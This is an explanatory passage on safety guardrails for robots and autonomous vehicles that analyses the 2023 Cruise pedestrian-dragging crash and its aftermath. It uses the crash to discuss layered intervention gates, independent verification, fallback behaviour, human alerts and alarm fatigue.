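At about 9:29 pm, a Cruise car with nobody on board and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane when the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver later fled.

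| Time after the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The front bumper hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 seconds | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 seconds | The car stops |
| 1.83 seconds | The car moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 seconds | Traction control reacts as her body resists the car's movement |
| 5.8 seconds | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers another stop |
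| 8.8 seconds | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The car's collision detector registered the impact but placed it on the side of the car instead of the front. To locate an impact, the detector used the tracked positions of nearby objects just before contact. At that moment, the lidar sensors could see only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, and the track did not match her actual position.

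After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop. For a side impact, its rules called for the milder response of pulling over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a labelling error in its map kept the system from accepting the spot as a place to stop.

The system pulled over because it was wrong about where the pedestrian was. Recognising her more reliably would not have prevented the pull-over. The system had lost and regained her classification several times, but Exponent found that this made no difference, because after a collision the software treats everything that isn't a vehicle as it would a pedestrian. A wide-angle camera on the left showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the system detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

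Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and investigated before driving on.

Koopman (2024) is more critical of the car's behaviour before the impact in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He stresses Exponent's own calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds earlier would have avoided contact, while Exponent stresses that a human driver would probably have hit her too. There is much less to argue about in the car's movement afterwards. Koopman holds that a car that has just struck a person and lost track of them should need at least a remote operator's permission to move.

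Cruise had designed the pull-over as a safety measure to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition" away from traffic. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, and doesn't guarantee the lowest possible risk.

The crash shows what can happen when a system acts on a wrong assessment after an event. Pulling over would have been reasonable if the assessment had been correct, but it was a terrible response to the actual collision. The car did not use a VLM check, so the crash is not evidence of how accurate such checks are.

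Comparing expected harms would have revealed the problem if the comparison had included the chance that the assessment was wrong. Suppose that staying put causes 1 unit of expected harm, because another car might hit the stationary one, and that dragging a trapped person causes 1,000. Pulling over is then justified only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 0.1%. The car had just hit something it treated as a person, and it had lost track of where that person was.

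### What changed afterwards

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. According to the recall notice from NHTSA (2023), the US road safety regulator, the collision detector may wrongly make the car try to pull over after a crash. In an announcement reprinted by Autonomous Vehicle International, Cruise described a software update for cases in which the car should stay still instead.

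Cruise said nine people left in December, including leaders in its legal, government affairs and safety teams. The chief executive had already left, and the company created the post of chief safety officer.

Part of the penalty was for several Cruise crash reports that NHTSA found incomplete, two of which left out the dragging. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay $1.5 million and submit a plan for complying better with the reporting rules.

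### Separating the verdict from the response

In the Cruise car, the label "side impact" led almost directly to a movement. The position paper on modular guardrails proposes to put more between the two, by giving its intervention layer two gates:

- The decision gate screens plans. It can reject one, ask for a new one or ask the user what they meant.
- The action gate screens the commands to the motors. It can slow the robot down, change its path or block a movement, whichever model proposed it.

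A recovery action should have to pass both gates, like any other action. Otherwise an alarm could let the robot bypass its own protections. For example, a robot that is normally not allowed to reach across a lit burner could do so to rescue a bottle.

The paper describes an example in which a robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot mid-movement with the pan in its gripper. In the proposed design, the monitoring layer instead marks a zone around the child that the robot must not enter. The zone extends 1 metre because of the heat, compared with 0.3 metres for an ordinary collision risk. The action gate slows the robot and sends it to a more distant spot on the counter. The decision gate steps in only if the action gate can't keep the pan outside the zone.

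This is a design argument, and the paper reports no experiment that tests it. Separation also doesn't help if the intervention layer acts on a wrong verdict without checking it. If the Cruise car's monitor had reported "pedestrian beside the car", a separate gate might well have allowed the pull-over.

The paper recommends that the monitor pass on its uncertainty in a form the gates can use, such as a region where an object might be. For the Cruise car, that region would have needed to include the space under the chassis, and a gate could then have blocked any movement until something ruled out an object there. For the spill, the monitor could pass on the area that may be wet, so that the action gate keeps the arm and anything electrical out of it.

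The layers also need to fail in different ways. The paper recommends that a guardrail share no parameters or training objectives with the models it monitors, and as little training data as possible. It notes that this is hard when the guardrail is a foundation model, since models from different developers often learn from similar data. A very different kind of monitor finally stopped the Cruise car by comparing wheel speeds, which involved no understanding of the accident. Koopman notes that without that stop, the car might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet.

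Finishing a movement is also different from achieving its purpose. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose gripper closes on empty air while every part of its software reports success. In the paper's system, a separate verifier examines evidence collected during the run and returns "success", "failure" or "replan", regardless of what the controller reported. The verifier judges whether the task is complete, but the same arrangement would suit checking a repair. A robot that has turned a knob shouldn't count the stove as off until something other than the arm's controller has confirmed it.

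### What to do while a slow model reasons

A careful verdict may take several seconds, and the robot has to do something in the meantime. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) proposed an influential answer for drones and self-driving vehicles, with two stages:

1. A fast detector turns each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with embeddings from normal operation.
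2. If the observation looks unusual, a slower language model decides whether the robot needs a fallback, and which one.

After the fast detector raises an alarm, the controller allows only movements that keep the prepared fallbacks possible until the slow model returns its result. For example, a drone that might have to land on either of two roofs would stay within reach of both.

HD-Guard, the fast-and-slow monitor from *HomeSafe-Bench*, lets the robot continue after a yellow label while the monitor's slow model runs. That can take long enough for the robot to finish pouring a glass of water. Pausing on yellow would be safer in many of these cases, but each false alarm would delay the robot by a few seconds.

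Pausing is usually easy during a post-action check because the arm is often already at rest. The robot can keep its camera on the suspected hazard, and it shouldn't close the cupboard or drive away, since either would make a later repair harder. Holding still is a poor fallback only when the robot is part of the danger, such as when it is holding a hot pan above someone's hand.

The Cruise car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, which was a good fallback, but it moved off about a twentieth of a second later. Its remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman concludes that waiting briefly for them would have been justified even if the car had blocked traffic. A household robot has even less reason to hurry, because it rarely puts anyone at risk by standing still in a kitchen.

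### Calling a person

A person may recognise a problem that the model can't, but only if the alert shows it. Within seconds of the crash, the Cruise car sent its remote centre a three-second video of the collision. It sent a 14-second version about three minutes later, but neither video showed the car dragging the pedestrian.

The remote operators also had a live connection, and one of them later described seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. But this information spread slowly within the company. About 20 minutes after the crash, the company's incident team rated it as minor, and didn't raise the rating for another hour and 40 minutes. The first company-wide message about the dragging went out at 3:45 am, more than six hours after the crash. One employee told the law firm's investigators that staff had abandoned the official response procedure because it was "too manually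 intensive".

An alert should therefore cover what the robot has done since the event as well as the event itself, and it should be short enough to use under pressure. For the suspected spill, it could read:

> **There may be water about 10 cm from the socket on the left worktop.** The patch appeared after the robot put down the jug. A second image, taken from the right, was unclear. The socket is on. The robot is holding still with an empty gripper. You can switch the socket off, ask the robot to wipe the patch, or dismiss the alert. If nobody replies within 30 seconds, the robot will switch the socket off.

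The alert should include images of the scene before the action, just after it and now. The person may still be wrong, as the human expert on TouchSafeBench often was with only two camera views.

When nobody replies, the robot should choose an action that does little harm if the alarm is false. For example, it can switch off a socket without a reply, but it shouldn't treat silence as permission to wipe around a live one.

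The reply may also come too late. The times from the Cruise crash come from a company with a staffed remote centre:

| Event | Time after the impact |
|---|---|
| Remote operators connect | Within 5 seconds |
| A bystander's emergency call reaches dispatchers | 2 minutes |
| Emergency services are on the scene | 8 minutes |
| Cruise's own support staff reach the car | 10 to 15 minutes |

Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A robot that detects a possible injury or fire should alert someone who can come to the scene, which a remote operator may not be able to do. People at the scene also need a way to control the robot. In San Francisco, the emergency crew had to use the car's communication link to ask the remote centre to keep the car in place while they freed the pedestrian.

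A homeowner may take much longer to reply than a paid operator. Suppose the average reply takes one minute, and the chance of a reply within t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/60). That chance is about 15% for the bottle that falls after 10 seconds, so calling a person will probably not prevent the fall. It is more than 99% for the pan that overheats in five minutes.

### When people stop answering

These figures depend on people taking every alarm seriously. The example check would raise about 54 alarms in 1,000 actions. At 60 actions an hour, that is one about every 18 minutes, and 11 out of 12 would be false. People who receive many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or not at all, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

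In a laboratory experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were real, a pattern called probability matching. The experiment did not involve robots, and an alert with a clear picture should help people pick out the real cases. But the pattern suggests that frequent false alarms could lead people to ignore real ones.

| When the robot calls a person | Real alarms sent | False alarms sent | Real alarms answered if people match |
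|---|---|---|---|
| After every alarm | 4.5 | 50 | 0.4 |
| Only after an independent second check agrees | 4.05 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The second check withholds some real alarms, but people answer more of the real ones overall because an alert that comes every two and a half hours and is right 62% of the time is worth looking at. Each false alert interrupts someone and also makes people less likely to answer the next real one. The value of 0.5 for calling a person in the spill example is therefore too low for a robot that calls often.

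The robot may need to send alarms about severe, fast-growing harm straight to a person, even if many are false. For other alarms, it can first take another picture or switch something off, and it can report minor findings together at the end of the task.
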